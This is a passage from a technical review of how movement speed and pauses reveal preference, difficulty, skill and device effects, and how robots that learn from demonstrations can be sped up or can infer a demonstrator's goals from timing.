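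*On the Measurement of Movement Difficulty in the Standard Approach* (Guiard and Olafsdottir, 2011) describes Fitts's law as a rule of thumb for people under time pressure. A demonstrator who isn't hurrying may take longer than the law predicts, so a slow reach doesn't prove that the target was hard to hit. Guiard and Olafsdottir also argue that the intercept c has no meaning, although researchers often treat it as the time a movement takes when accuracy doesn't matter. The index of difficulty is zero only when the target is twice as wide as the distance to its centre, which means the hand starts at the target's edge.

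Accuracy takes time because the commands the brain sends to the muscles are noisy. Herz and Brown (2023), in *Moving, fast and slow*, a review of slowness in Parkinson's disease, explain that faster movements need larger commands, which carry more noise. To cover 30 centimetres in half the time, the hand has to accelerate four times as hard. If noise grows in proportion to the command, the random errors in force are also four times as large. But they have only half as long to push the hand off course, so the error at the target grows by less, about 41% in a simple model where the error in force at each instant is independent of the one before.

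### Reward, effort and time

People rarely move as slowly as they can, even though slow movements are accurate. Moving slowly delays whatever the person is moving for. Herz and Brown describe a theory in which people choose the speed that gives them the highest rate of benefit, which is the reward minus the effort, all divided by the time taken.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let R be what it is worth to the person to have the mug on the shelf, and let the effort of a trip lasting T seconds be E/T, so that a trip in half the time takes twice the effort. The rate of benefit is then

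(R − E/T) / T

This is highest when T = 2E/R. If R is 10 and E is 20, the best time is 4 seconds. At 3 or 5 seconds the person would get less per second, because of the extra effort in the first case and the delay in the second. (Real movements also use energy for every second they last. In this formula, that would lower the rate by the same amount at every duration, so the best time would stay the same.)

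If the mug is heavier and E rises to 40, the best time becomes 8 seconds. If E stays at 20 but the person cares half as much about the result, so that R falls to 5, the best time is also 8 seconds. Without measuring E or R separately, an observer who sees an 8-second trip can't tell whether the mug is heavier or the person cares less about the result.

R is also the value of finishing the trip, which differs from how strongly someone prefers one option. Someone who values both shelves at 10 has no preference between them, but moves at the same speed as someone who values the upper shelf at 10 and the lower one at 0. In the theory, a person with a weak preference moves slowly only if they also have little to gain from either option.

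In *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*, Berret, Castanier and colleagues (2018) use a related model in which people minimise the sum of effort and a cost of time. They calculate the effort from a model of the arm, then infer the cost of time that would explain why the person didn't move more slowly. The model fits each person's speed well, but this is weak evidence for the theory because they choose the cost of time to produce that fit. They acknowledge that the inferred cost could include anything that grows as the movement goes on.

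### Speed and expected reward

Experiments support the main prediction, that people move faster when they expect a reward, but the effect can be tiny. In the first experiment in *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* (Korbisch and Ahmed, 2026), 42 people held a robotic handle and reached 10 centimetres out to a target and back. Before each block of trials, the researchers told participants how often each of the four targets would give a reward: never, a third of the time, two thirds of the time, or always. The reward was a yellow flash and a high-pitched tone, and it didn't affect anyone's pay.

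Each trial showed only one target, so participants had nothing to decide. Their peak outward speed was still about 1.6% higher for the target that always gave a reward than for the one that never did.

Their speed on the way back depended on the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. For a target that gives a reward a third of the time, the error is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 when the reward comes and −0.33 when it doesn't. People came back faster after good surprises than after bad ones, and the difference appeared 212 milliseconds after the feedback. Return speed rose by about 1.2% from the worst surprise to the best. A demonstrator might similarly speed up or slow down halfway through a task because of something they have just seen, even though they were certain throughout about what to do next.

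In the second experiment, 22 people had to learn the rewards by experience. Each block had 144 trials with a single target, followed by 36 in which participants chose between two targets and earned extra pay for picking the more rewarding one. At the start of a block, their speed was unrelated to the rewards. By the end of the single-target trials, they were moving faster towards the more rewarding targets.

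Korbisch and Ahmed then compared each person's relative speed towards each target direction in the single-target trials with how often they later chose that direction. People tended to choose the directions they had moved faster in, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.194. This means that, ignoring ties, the faster of two randomly chosen speeds goes with the more frequent choice about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using only the last 36 single-target trials to predict the choices in the same block lowered the correlation to 0.104, which corresponds to about 55%.

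This is too weak to infer one person's preference from one movement, even though the speeds were averages over many trials. The relationship was even weaker for single movements. When the same target appeared twice in a row, the change in its estimated value had a correlation of 0.058 with the change in speed, so it explained about 0.3% of the variation in how much speed changed.

Part of the link between speed and choice also came from the mechanics of the arm. The arm has less inertia in some directions, which made them easier, and people both moved faster in those directions and chose them more often. A demonstrator might likewise move faster toward a shelf that is easy to reach and choose it more often, because it is comfortable rather than because they think mugs belong there.

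When participants chose between two targets, their peak speed varied with the expected reward of the target they chose, but not with how much better it was than the alternative. Response time varied with both. This fits the theory's distinction between the value of finishing and the strength of a preference, and suggests that the delay before a reach is better evidence of a close choice than the reach's speed.

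Larger stakes don't always make people faster either. *Fragile streak goals elicit multimodal pressure responses and late-stage performance decline* tested people who were trying to complete a streak of successes and found no evidence that they moved more vigorously near the end.

### Separating time from energy

A long movement takes more time and a fast one takes more energy, and either could change how people behave before they move. Saleri Lunazzi, Reynaud and Thura (2021) varied time and energy separately in *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making*. Their 31 participants watched 15 tokens jump one by one from a central circle into a circle on the left or right, and predicted which side would end up with more. They answered by moving a handle to a target whenever they were ready. In a simpler task, they moved to a target on a signal, with nothing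 to decide.

The researchers fixed the distance and duration of the movement in each block of trials, so the experiment measured when people started moving but not how fast they would have chosen to go.

| Type of movement | Distance | Average duration | Average peak speed | Response time with nothing to decide | Decision time in the token task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 cm | 0.60 s | 13 cm/s | 0.420 s | 1.104 s |
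| Costs more time | 12 cm | 1.08 s | 15 cm/s | 0.475 s | 1.033 s |
| Costs more energy | 12 cm | 0.64 s | 29 cm/s | 0.414 s | 1.092 s |

When the movement took longer, people were slower to start it but quicker to decide. The extra energy had no significant effect on the average time for either, although some individuals became faster and others slower. Saleri Lunazzi and colleagues suggest that people shortened their decisions to make up for some of the time they would lose on the movement. Practice might also have made later decisions quicker, because participants always did the ordinary movements first, but it should have had a similar effect in the high-energy condition, where decision times barely changed.

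Only 14 of the 31 people decided significantly faster when the movement was long, and five decided more slowly. A quick start toward a distant shelf could therefore mean that the demonstrator has a strong preference, or that they are cutting the decision short because the trip will take a while.

### Fast and slow people

People differ greatly in how fast they choose to move. Berret and colleagues asked 38 people to point at large targets with an outstretched arm at a comfortable pace. Their average speeds ranged from 20 to 84 degrees per second.

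The researchers measured vigour by how little extra time a person took for longer movements. Differences between people accounted for 72% of the variation in vigour, differences between sessions for 11%, and differences between blocks of trials within a session for 17%. This suggests that habitual speed is not just a matter of mood or attention on the day, which would have caused much more variation between sessions.

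Other studies have found similar consistency:

- Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026), in *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, had 20 people make wrist movements freely and against two levels of resistance. Everyone tended to slow down when the resistance increased, but 81% of the variation in vigour was still between people.
- Zarandi, Stucchi and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the preferred hand on drawing movement*, asked 40 people to draw ellipses at their normal pace. The time per ellipse ranged from 0.89 seconds for the fastest person to 3.99 for the slowest, while one person's successive ellipses typically varied by less than 5%. People who were slow with one hand were also slow with the other (r = 0.94).

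It is less clear why some people move more vigorously than others. Berret and colleagues found that people who were more prone to boredom moved more vigorously, but this explained only 11% of the differences between people. Neither arm inertia nor impulsivity was significantly related to vigour.

A person's habitual speed can also change with the setting. When Verdel and colleagues connected pairs of people with a virtual elastic band, both partners moved faster than they had alone, at least without added resistance. A robot's controls can slow people down, so a speed recorded with bare hands may poorly predict how fast someone will move while demonstrating.

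### Slowness in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease makes people move slowly. Many patients also lose motivation, a symptom called apathy, but Herz and Brown present evidence that apathy and slowness are largely separate problems. A patient's slow movement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they want the result less.

In a study by Le Bouc and colleagues, patients squeezed a handle for varying amounts of money. Those whose force increased less than usual when the reward went up tended to have more severe apathy. Patients also built up force more slowly than healthy people, whatever the reward, and those who built it up most slowly tended to have more severe slowness of movement. The two symptoms can also change separately after deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes. Some patients move much better but lose interest in their hobbies.

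Moving slowly is also different from being unable to move fast. In an experiment by Mazzoni and colleagues, seven patients on medication had to make a set number of reaches at required speeds. They succeeded, with the same accuracy as healthy people, but needed more attempts. The researchers concluded that the patients were able to use the energy but less inclined to. Herz and Brown doubt that this explains slowness in general. Patients with severe symptoms who are off medication might not reach those speeds at all, and very slow movements actually use more energy. Patients are also slow to relax a grip, which wastes effort. Herz and Brown think the disease makes it harder to switch between holding still and moving, but they concede that people would usually behave the same way whether they were less inclined to make an effort or less able to.

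A robot that watched such a patient put a mug away would have no reason to conclude that the patient was unsure where it went or didn't care. The same applies to a healthy person who moves slowly.

### Comparing people with themselves

Raw speed can't be compared between people, whose habits and abilities differ, or between tasks, which require different distances, accuracy and effort. To be useful, a measure must at least compare a person's speed with their usual speed on the same movement.

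*Factorial variation of saccade vigor with dual decision processes* (Lyu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of measure for eye movements in two monkeys. It divides the peak speed of each movement by the speed expected from that monkey for a target in that direction and at that distance. A score of 1 means the movement was as fast as expected, and a lower score means it was slower. If someone usually takes 4 seconds to carry a mug to the upper shelf and takes 4.4 seconds today, a similar score based on average speed would be 4 / 4.4, or 0.91. A person who always takes 5.5 seconds would score 1.

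Even with this correction, the two monkeys reacted differently to the same difficulties. They had to find the odd-coloured shape among eight and look at it only if it was elongated. One monkey's eye movements were about 3% slower when the colours were harder to tell apart, and slightly faster when the shape was harder to judge. The other monkey's eye movements were about 2% slower when the shape was harder to judge, and the difficulty of telling the colours apart had no significant effect overall. A robot would therefore have to learn how doubt changes each person's speed, as well as their usual speed.

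It would also need enough recordings to know what is usual. *How many trials are needed in kinematic analysis of reach-to-grasp?* studied people with stroke as they reached for a glass and drank. Averaging two or three trials gave reliable values for most measures, but the reliability of peak speed was still poor or moderate after nine. Detecting small effects takes far more trials. If a person's speed varies by 10% from trial to trial, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.6% difference, like the effect of expected reward in Korbisch and Ahmed's first experiment, would require about 600 trials in each condition.

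Reward still affects speed when each person is compared only with themselves. Someone who is slower than usual may be unsure, or may expect less from the result this time. Using the same mug and shelf in every run helps keep the expected reward constant, but recent outcomes also affect speed. In Korbisch and Ahmed's first experiment, people moved about 1.5% faster after a rewarded trial than after an unrewarded one, which is nearly as large as the difference between a guaranteed reward and none. A demonstrator who has just seen the robot succeed may also speed up without being any surer of where the mug should go.

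## How controls and precise tasks slow robot demonstrations

Comparing a demonstrator's speed with their usual speed only works if they keep using the same controls. Someone who guides a robot's arm smoothly by hand may stop every few seconds when using a joystick, even when doing the same task for the same reasons.

### One task, three sets of controls

Vanc and colleagues had eight people teach a robot three tasks by guiding its arm, by joystick and by hand gestures. The participants first did each task with one of their own hands, so they knew what the robot had to do. These are the average lengths of their demonstrations:

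| Controls | Moving a peg to a bowl | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand | 17.4 s | 19.5 s | 24.0 s |
| Joystick | 26.1 s | 39.2 s | 65.3 s |
| Hand gestures | 38.2 s | 41.6 s | 74.8 s |

The peg task took 1.5 times as long with the joystick as with guiding by hand, and the cable task took 2.7 times as long. Picking up the peg requires little wrist rotation, which suits a joystick, but the cable has to go around a fixture while staying in contact with it.

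Joystick users spent some of the extra time thinking about which button to press. Someone who stops to find the button that turns the gripper is unsure about the controls, so telling them which bowl to use wouldn't help. Most failures came from slipped grasps, poor alignment and unfinished steps, and few came from misunderstanding the goal.

The slower demonstrations weren't always worse. When the robot replayed the recordings, it succeeded with the peg 99% of the time after joystick teaching and 88% after guidance by hand.

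The controls also affect how unusual a delay is. For the cable, the standard deviation of demonstration time was 5.4 seconds with guidance by hand and 26.2 seconds with the joystick. A demonstration 20 seconds longer than average would stand out with hand guidance but be ordinary with the joystick.

### No fixed correction for the device

*DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the slowdown from a control device is not a constant factor that a robot could divide out. The researchers compared three ways of controlling a robot arm with a many-jointed hand. With their own system, DexDirect, the person drags the arm by a handle while a webcam tracks the fingers of their other hand. TeleDex uses a handheld device, and AnyTeleop follows the person's arm and hand by camera.

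Ten people who were new to DexDirect, TeleDex and AnyTeleop did the same five tasks with each system. They had two minutes to repeat each task as many times as they could, or three minutes for pulling a block out of a Jenga tower. They produced 481 successful demonstrations with DexDirect, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop. The robot and finger-tracking program were the same throughout, and the order of the systems varied between participants.

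Successful demonstrations of unplugging a USB connector averaged 5.9 seconds with DexDirect and 10.4 with TeleDex, 1.8 times as long. For the Jenga block, the averages were 10.5 and 49.8 seconds, a ratio of 4.8. AnyTeleop was slower than TeleDex for the connector but faster for the block, at 35.5 seconds. These averages leave out failed attempts, which made up more than half of the AnyTeleop attempts at the block. A robot would therefore need a separate correction for each combination of device and task.

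Participants found DexDirect less mentally but more physically demanding than the other systems. Kim and colleagues didn't separately measure how much of the difference came from lag, from translating one's movements into the robot's, or from being unable to feel contact through a handle.

### Moving and waiting

Lag caused trouble in one task, typing "bot" on a keyboard. With AnyTeleop, the robot responded so late that people couldn't press and release a key quickly, and the same key often registered several times. Nobody completed the task with that system.

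Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how lag affects the time people need for a simple task. They concluded that in some circumstances they could predict this time from measurements that did not depend on the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, then found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, stopped until they could see its result, then made the next one.

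Suppose a demonstrator moves the mug by remote control and sees the effect of each command 1.5 seconds late. They send the arm halfway to the cupboard, wait to see where it stopped, and then send it the rest of the way. The recording shows 2 seconds of movement, a stop of about 1.5 seconds, and another 2 seconds of movement. This matches the halting run, but the demonstrator had no doubt about which shelf to use.

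Precise tasks need more of these waits. If each movement made without feedback misses by a tenth of its length, a first movement from 60 centimetres away leaves an error of 6 centimetres, a second leaves 6 millimetres, and a third leaves 0.6 millimetres. Two movements with one wait between them are therefore enough to place the mug within a centimetre of its target, but placing it within a millimetre takes a third movement and a second wait. Small targets take longer even without lag, as Fitts's law describes, but lag makes the person stop completely for some of that extra time.

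People can suppress the move-and-pause strategy if they have to. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes a path-following experiment with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Participants began to move and pause in early trials, so the researchers prevented this with a time limit and a set pace. A smooth recording made under a delay may therefore reflect the instructions the person received.

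Some devices are designed to slow people down. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) describes a handheld gripper for recording demonstrations without a robot. Its handle vibrates when the person exceeds the robot's limits on speed or position. Someone who slows down when it vibrates may have no doubts about the task.

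### Running a robot faster than its teacher

Practice doesn't fully overcome these problems. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observe in *DemoSpeedup* that even people with over 100 hours of experience struggle to control robot arms as fluently as their own hands. They blame the restricted view, the missing sense of touch, lag, and the differences between human and robot arms. A robot working alone isn't slowed by an operator's difficulties, so it may be able to do the task faster than the person who taught it.

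One way to make a robot move faster than the demonstration is to thin out the recording before training. Keeping every second sample puts the target positions about twice as far apart. If the robot still moves from one target to the next in a fiftieth of a second, it travels about twice as fast.

Guo and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks with two common kinds of policy. ACT predicts a short sequence of actions at once, and diffusion policy produces such a sequence by gradually removing random noise. Doubling the speed raised the success rate in all four combinations of task and policy, and tripling it lowered the rate in all four. For example, ACT successfully transferred a cube 72% of the time at the original speed, 80% at double speed and 47% at triple speed.

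The researchers think faster policies can do better because they make fewer predictions per task, which gives small errors less chance to accumulate. The improvement therefore means that these tasks didn't require the original pace, but not that the demonstrators were wrong to move slowly.

Going faster still without more failures requires speeding up some parts of the demonstration more than others. To choose those parts, DemoSpeedup first trains a policy on the original recordings and samples many predicted actions for each moment. If the predictions are similar, it treats the moment as one that requires precision. If they differ widely, it assumes that the person could have moved in many ways, and speeds that part up more.

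Entropy measures this spread. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each action. DemoSpeedup uses a version for continuous movements. If demonstrators carrying a mug through open air are equally likely to take any of four directions, the entropy is 2 bits. If 97% take the same direction as they approach the shelf and 1% take each of the other three, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

DemoSpeedup also avoids discarding data. To make a stretch four times faster, it makes four copies, each starting one sample later than the last, and keeps every fourth sample of each copy. The 75 samples from the mug's stop would become four stops of 18 or 19 samples, each lasting just under 0.4 seconds. Without this step, average success in a test with ACT fell from 56% to 29%.

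Across 11 simulated tasks, ACT policies trained this way were on average 2.1 times as fast as ordinary ones, and they succeeded 82% of the time instead of 77%. On a real robot, sorting bottles took 20 seconds instead of 57 and succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts instead of 29. A diffusion policy that handled chopsticks, a bowl and a plate took 39 seconds instead of 61, but it succeeded in only 17 of 33 attempts instead of 19.

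*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the shape of the movement instead. It approximates the path with straight lines and slows the robot where the approximation needs many points close together, and whenever the gripper is about to open or close. Unlike DemoSpeedup, SAIL changes the speed while the robot is working and leaves the training recordings at their original pace.

In simulation, SAIL lifted an object 4.0 times as fast as the demonstrations and succeeded every time. When fitting a square nut onto a peg, it was only 1.2 times as fast and succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 83% for an ordinary policy. Removing its speed adjustments lowered success on the precise tasks by up to 31%.

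On real robots, SAIL was up to 3.2 times as fast as the demonstrations, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts at stacking cups and 30% at folding cloth. A policy set to run at five times the normal speed did worse than SAIL on both tasks. Without results at normal speed, it is unclear how many of the failures were due to speed.

### Consistency, simplicity and precision

A simple movement can still need care. In *VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a robot carried a tower of loose wooden blocks to another platform. The path was nearly straight, so SAIL's labelling method marked the whole transfer as safe to speed up, and the tower fell apart. DemoSpeedup kept switching between fast and slow, which also made the tower fall.

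Their own method, VOLT, gives a video of the whole demonstration to a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. The model labels each stretch "speed-up" or "maintain-speed", and it identified carrying the tower as needing care. Across five tasks, the resulting policies were on average about 2.1 times as fast as ordinary ones, with similar success rates.

*ESPADA* (Kim, Pahk and colleagues, 2025; a different Kim from the DexDirect study) also uses the meaning of the scene. Its program tracks the three-dimensional distance between the gripper and each object. A language model uses these distances and a description of the scene to identify which parts of one demonstration need precision. The program then aligns the other demonstrations with this one and copies its labels to them.

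They tested ESPADA on a real robot with five tasks, running the precise parts at twice the original speed and the rest at four times. These are the results for ACT policies:

| Training data | Handling bowls and cups | Picking from a conveyor | Average success, five tasks | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 8/20 | 13/20 | 76% | 1.0× |
| DemoSpeedup | 1/20 | 1/20 | 36% | 2.6× |
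| ESPADA | 16/20 | 18/20 | 90% | 2.3× |

In the task with bowls and cups, DemoSpeedup shortened the delicate grasp of the cup too much. But the difference between 16 successes and 1 depends on the kind of policy. With diffusion policies, both methods succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts at this task, while a policy trained on the original demonstrations never succeeded.

ESPADA's advantage also disappeared in seven simulated household tasks. ACT policies averaged 73% success with ESPADA, 78% with DemoSpeedup and 74% at the original speed. In a plate-moving task, ESPADA lowered the success rate from 54% to 24%. Kim and colleagues suspect that some of ESPADA's failures occurred because the objects briefly left the camera's view.

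The conveyor task shows two ways the spread of predicted actions can mislead. The robot has to keep still until a packet of curry reaches the right place. The policy's predictions varied widely during this wait, so DemoSpeedup classified it as casual movement and lowered the arm too early. The predictions were similar during repetitive scooping, so DemoSpeedup classified the scooping as precise, although it didn't require fine control.

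Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues found a similar problem in their tasks. The objects started in different places but always went to the same destination, so people moved in much the same way there. The researchers think this consistency led DemoSpeedup to protect more of the task than necessary. The movements might have varied more if the destination had changed between demonstrations, even if placing the object had been just as easy.

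### Necessary and removable slowness

Choosing the right parts of a demonstration to speed up can matter more than the total time saved. VOLT's policy for inserting a plug took 19.3 seconds and succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 46.1 seconds and 53% for a policy trained on the original demonstrations. When the researchers removed the examples and most of the guidance from VOLT's instructions, the resulting policy took about as long, 18.9 seconds, but it hurried through the grasp and succeeded only 32% of the time.

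VOLT tripled the speed of the parts labelled "speed-up" in this task and left the rest unchanged, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the original time those parts took. If they took a fraction f, the new time should be (1 − f) + f/3 of the old one. The observed ratio is 19.3/46.1, or 0.42, which gives an f of about 0.87. This is probably too high if the slower policy spent some of its 46 seconds correcting mistakes.

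Even careful movements were somewhat slower than necessary. For the block tower and two other tasks, the researchers ran the parts labelled "maintain-speed" at twice the demonstrated speed. The robot still transferred the tower more reliably than with a policy trained on the original demonstrations.

If a robot succeeds after researchers shorten part of a demonstration, the task didn't need all of that time, at least for that robot in those conditions. Failures are harder to interpret because the robot may be unable to go faster even if a person could have made the same movement in less time. Arachchige and colleagues saw a simulated arm throw a can out of the workspace at high speed, and Guo and colleagues had to adjust some grippers that couldn't keep up.

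None of these methods measures what the demonstrator was thinking. DemoSpeedup comes closest to measuring indecision, since its score rises when the recordings contain different actions for the same situation. But if 25 demonstrators always used the upper shelf and 25 always used the lower one, and all of them were certain, the predictions would split evenly at the point where the paths diverge, just as they would for 50 people who didn't care which shelf they used.

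A robot's success without a pause doesn't show why the demonstrator paused, either. The robot might skip the stop in the halting run and still get the mug to the upper shelf, whether the demonstrator had been choosing a shelf, looking for a button or waiting for a delayed picture. The demonstrator may also have stopped to check the brackets and found them sound. That check would look unnecessary in every test with the same cupboard, but a robot that had learned to skip it could drop the mug in a kitchen where a bracket was loose.

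## Adding timing to a model of the demonstrator

A robot can't tell from one pause why a demonstrator stopped, but it can estimate how likely each cause is. To do that, it needs a model that gives a probability for the timing of a movement as well as its path:

P(path, timing | goal, preference, difficulty, skill, device)

This is the probability of a recording, given what the demonstrator is trying to do and how sure they are of it, how much more they value one option than another, how hard the movement is, how well they handle the robot, and which controls they use. It splits into two factors:

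P(path | goal, preference, …) × P(timing | path, goal, preference, …)

The first factor comes from the noisy-choice model, which by itself gave the quick and halting runs with the mug the same probability whenever the reward depended only on positions. The second factor can distinguish the two runs because a 1.5-second stop is more likely under some conditions than others.

### What each term adds

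| Term | What it helps to predict | How to measure it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Where the path ends, and stops to work out where it should end | Tell the person the goal and see which pauses disappear |
| Preference | Which option the person picks, and how long a close choice takes | Offer the same choice many times without the robot |
| Difficulty | Slow movement in narrow gaps and near small targets | Measure the gaps and targets, and time people who know what to do |
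| Skill | Extra time and corrections by this person | Time the person on a task with only one possible goal |
| Device | Waits for a delayed picture, and stops to find a button | Measure the lag, and compare the controls with the person's own hand |

The last three terms are easier to measure because a researcher can remove the choice. If the cupboard has a single shelf and the person knows to use it, any pauses must have a cause other than choosing a shelf. The model has no term for doubt about the world, such as whether a bracket will hold, so a robot would need a sixth term to detect such doubt.

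Gates and colleagues used a smaller model of this kind to predict how observers interpret a delay. It gives a joint probability for which of two items a person picks and how long they take. Bayes' rule converts this into probabilities for how much the person values each item. The model includes the person's caution and their sensitivity to differences in value, but not the difficulty of the task, the person's skill or the device they use. Leaving these out is reasonable for reaching into one of two bowls, but not for steering a robot arm.

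*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows mathematically that a program given only people's choices can't always adapt to a new person's reward function, but one also given response times can. The result assumes that everyone has the same fixed decision thresholds, so a cautious person could still seem to have weak preferences.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose exactly one of four causes affects a demonstration: the movement needs precision, the person doubts the goal, the person has only a weak preference, or the device slows the person down. The robot starts with a probability for each cause. It first takes into account a 1.5-second pause, then that the arm stopped where the paths to the two shelves diverge.

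| Cause | Probability at the start | Chance of a 1.5 s pause | Probability after the pause | Chance that the pause falls at the fork | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Goal doubt | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Weak preference | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Device | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

To update on the pause, the robot multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a pause under that cause. This gives 0.20, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.12. These add up to 0.50, so the robot divides each by 0.50 to make them add up to one. It then repeats both steps with the chances for the location.

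The pause barely changes the probabilities because it is about equally likely under all four causes. Its location changes them much more, since a need for precision would rarely stop the arm at the fork. But this depends on the kitchen's layout. If the kettle stood right beside the fork, the probability of a pause there under precision might be 0.4 instead of 0.05, and precision would again be the most likely cause, at 0.38.

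Goal doubt stays twice as likely as weak preference. Both causes give the same chance of a pause and the same chance that it falls at the fork, so the 2:1 ratio comes entirely from the starting probabilities. More recordings of the same kind would not change it. A different test, such as making the lower shelf slightly more convenient, could change it. If this ended the pause 80% of the time with a weak preference and 10% of the time with goal doubt, seeing the pause end would change the ratio from 2:1 to 1:4.

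### How much people rely on timing

In their Sokoban experiment, Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of solvability, meaning whether a goal can be achieved. Nine of the 23 puzzles that participants tried to solve were impossible. The 95 people in the analysis later judged a player's goal on a six-point scale, and the researchers converted these ratings into probabilities.

Before seeing any moves, people slightly favoured achievable goals, giving an average probability of 0.59 to the achievable goal when the other was impossible. They may have treated impossible goals as very hard ones, because they favoured an easy goal over a hard one about as much as over an impossible one.

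A simple formula describes this tendency. Each goal gets a difficulty score of 5 plus the number of moves in its shortest solution, and an impossible goal counts as needing 26 moves. The probability of goal A is goal B's score divided by the sum of both scores. If A takes 10 moves and B is impossible, the scores are 15 and 31, so the probability of A is 31/46, or about 0.67. Across 20 maps, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's average judgements.

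On maps where the player's move pointed to one goal, solvability hardly mattered after that move. A step towards the achievable goal raised that goal's average probability from 0.56 to 0.81, and a step towards the impossible goal lowered it to 0.24. People evidently accepted that a player might be pursuing an impossible goal.

Odds make it easier to compare the effects of actions and timing. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, for example. These figures are rough because they come from average judgements:

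| What differed | Probability of the same goal in the two cases | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the key move | 0.81 and 0.24 | 13.5 |
| Short or long pause, one easy and one hard goal | 0.86 and 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Short or long pause, one route to one goal and two to the other | 0.58 and 0.56 | 1.1 |

Zhang and colleagues also modelled the observers, multiplying a starting probability for each goal by one factor for the player's actions and another for their timing. Overall, a model without the timing factor best matched the observers' judgements. Adding timing improved the predictions for maps with one easy and one hard goal but worsened them for the other maps. This suggests that the observers relied little on timing, although the pauses may have contained more information than they used.

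The earlier study *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023) found that a model of planning time could improve programs that infer goals. The improvement could be substantial when few actions had been observed.

When people correct a robot, timing also helps most at an early stage. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into coloured holes. The researchers had programmed the arm to make some mistakes, such as heading for a hole of the wrong colour, and participants could take hold of it and move it at any time.

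Wang and colleagues tried to infer the correct hole from when the person intervened, from where the person took hold and which way they first pushed, or from all of these. Combining timing with position and direction gave the most accurate estimates for corrections made before the last tenth of the robot's path. When later corrections were included, position and direction alone did better. Timing also added nothing once the person let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the correct hole.

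Similarly, once the mug is on the upper shelf, the timing of the movement can add little information about which shelf the person chose. It might still help show how sure they were, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

### One path with different timings

Zhou and colleagues isolated timing by showing viewers a robot arm that carried a cup along the same path every time. Trips with a pause took as long overall as trips without one, so the viewers weren't reacting to a longer trip.

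The arm seemed more confident when it moved faster and less confident when it paused, and pausing had the larger effect. Only speed affected how heavy the cup seemed. A model that combined slow movement and pauses into a single measure of slowness would not capture this difference.

In another experiment, 40 viewers found the arm less confident the more often it changed speed. But of the speed patterns tested, they rated starting fast and then slowing down as the most confident. Many commented that the arm was slowing to hand over the cup smoothly. A demonstrator who slows down near the shelf may likewise look careful rather than unsure.

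Zhou and colleagues explain these judgements with a Bayesian model. They assume viewers expect the robot to choose its timing to keep some cost low:

P(timing | path, state) ∝ exp(−λ × cost)

This has the same form as the noisy-choice model, with a cost in place of a reward and λ in place of β. For confidence, the cost is the duration multiplied by a constant, plus the robot's remaining uncertainty at the end. The robot gathers information as it goes, and does so faster when it moves slowly or stops. Its uncertainty is 1 divided by its total information.

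The mug example illustrates this, using mostly invented numbers. Suppose the arm gathers 1 unit of information per second when still and 0.1 when moving. The quick run then gathers 0.4 units and the halting run 1.9. As in Zhou and colleagues' model, a confident robot starts with 1 unit and an unsure one with 0.5.

| Robot at the start | Uncertainty after the quick run | Uncertainty after the halting run | Reduction from pausing |
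|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Unsure | 1.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

If each second carries a penalty of 0.35, the penalty for the pause is about 0.53, so only the unsure robot gains from pausing. With λ at 5 and no other timings to choose from, the confident robot would pause 31% of the time and the unsure one 70%. After seeing the pause, a viewer who initially thought the two equally likely would put the probability that the robot started out unsure at 0.69.

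The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the average confidence ratings for eight timings. Zhou and colleagues had fitted its three parameters to those same ratings, which could have inflated the correlation. But when they fitted the model to random ratings in the same way, the average correlation was only 0.3. They still needed to test the model on new timings.

Their model for weight reached a correlation of 0.93. It assumes the robot tries to limit the momentum of the cup, so the inferred weight depends on average speed. A pause that leaves the total duration unchanged therefore does not affect the inferred weight.

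In the confidence model, the only reason to stop is to gather information. Viewers may think this way, but a robot that applied the model to a demonstrator would treat a pause to wait for a delayed picture as doubt.

### A baseline for each person

The chances in the worked example should depend on who is giving the demonstration. Suppose a person practises with the same joystick, an open path and a single shelf, and stops for about 1.5 seconds in nine runs out of ten. They have nothing to decide and no narrow gap to get through, so the robot could raise their chance of a pause caused by the device from 0.4 to 0.9. The final probability of goal doubt would then fall from 0.51 to 0.42, and the final probability of the device would rise from 0.17 to 0.31.

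Practice runs can't provide every number in the table. To learn how often this person pauses when they are unsure what the goal is, a researcher would have to create that uncertainty, for example by withholding the instruction in some runs.

### Counting only the relevant stillness

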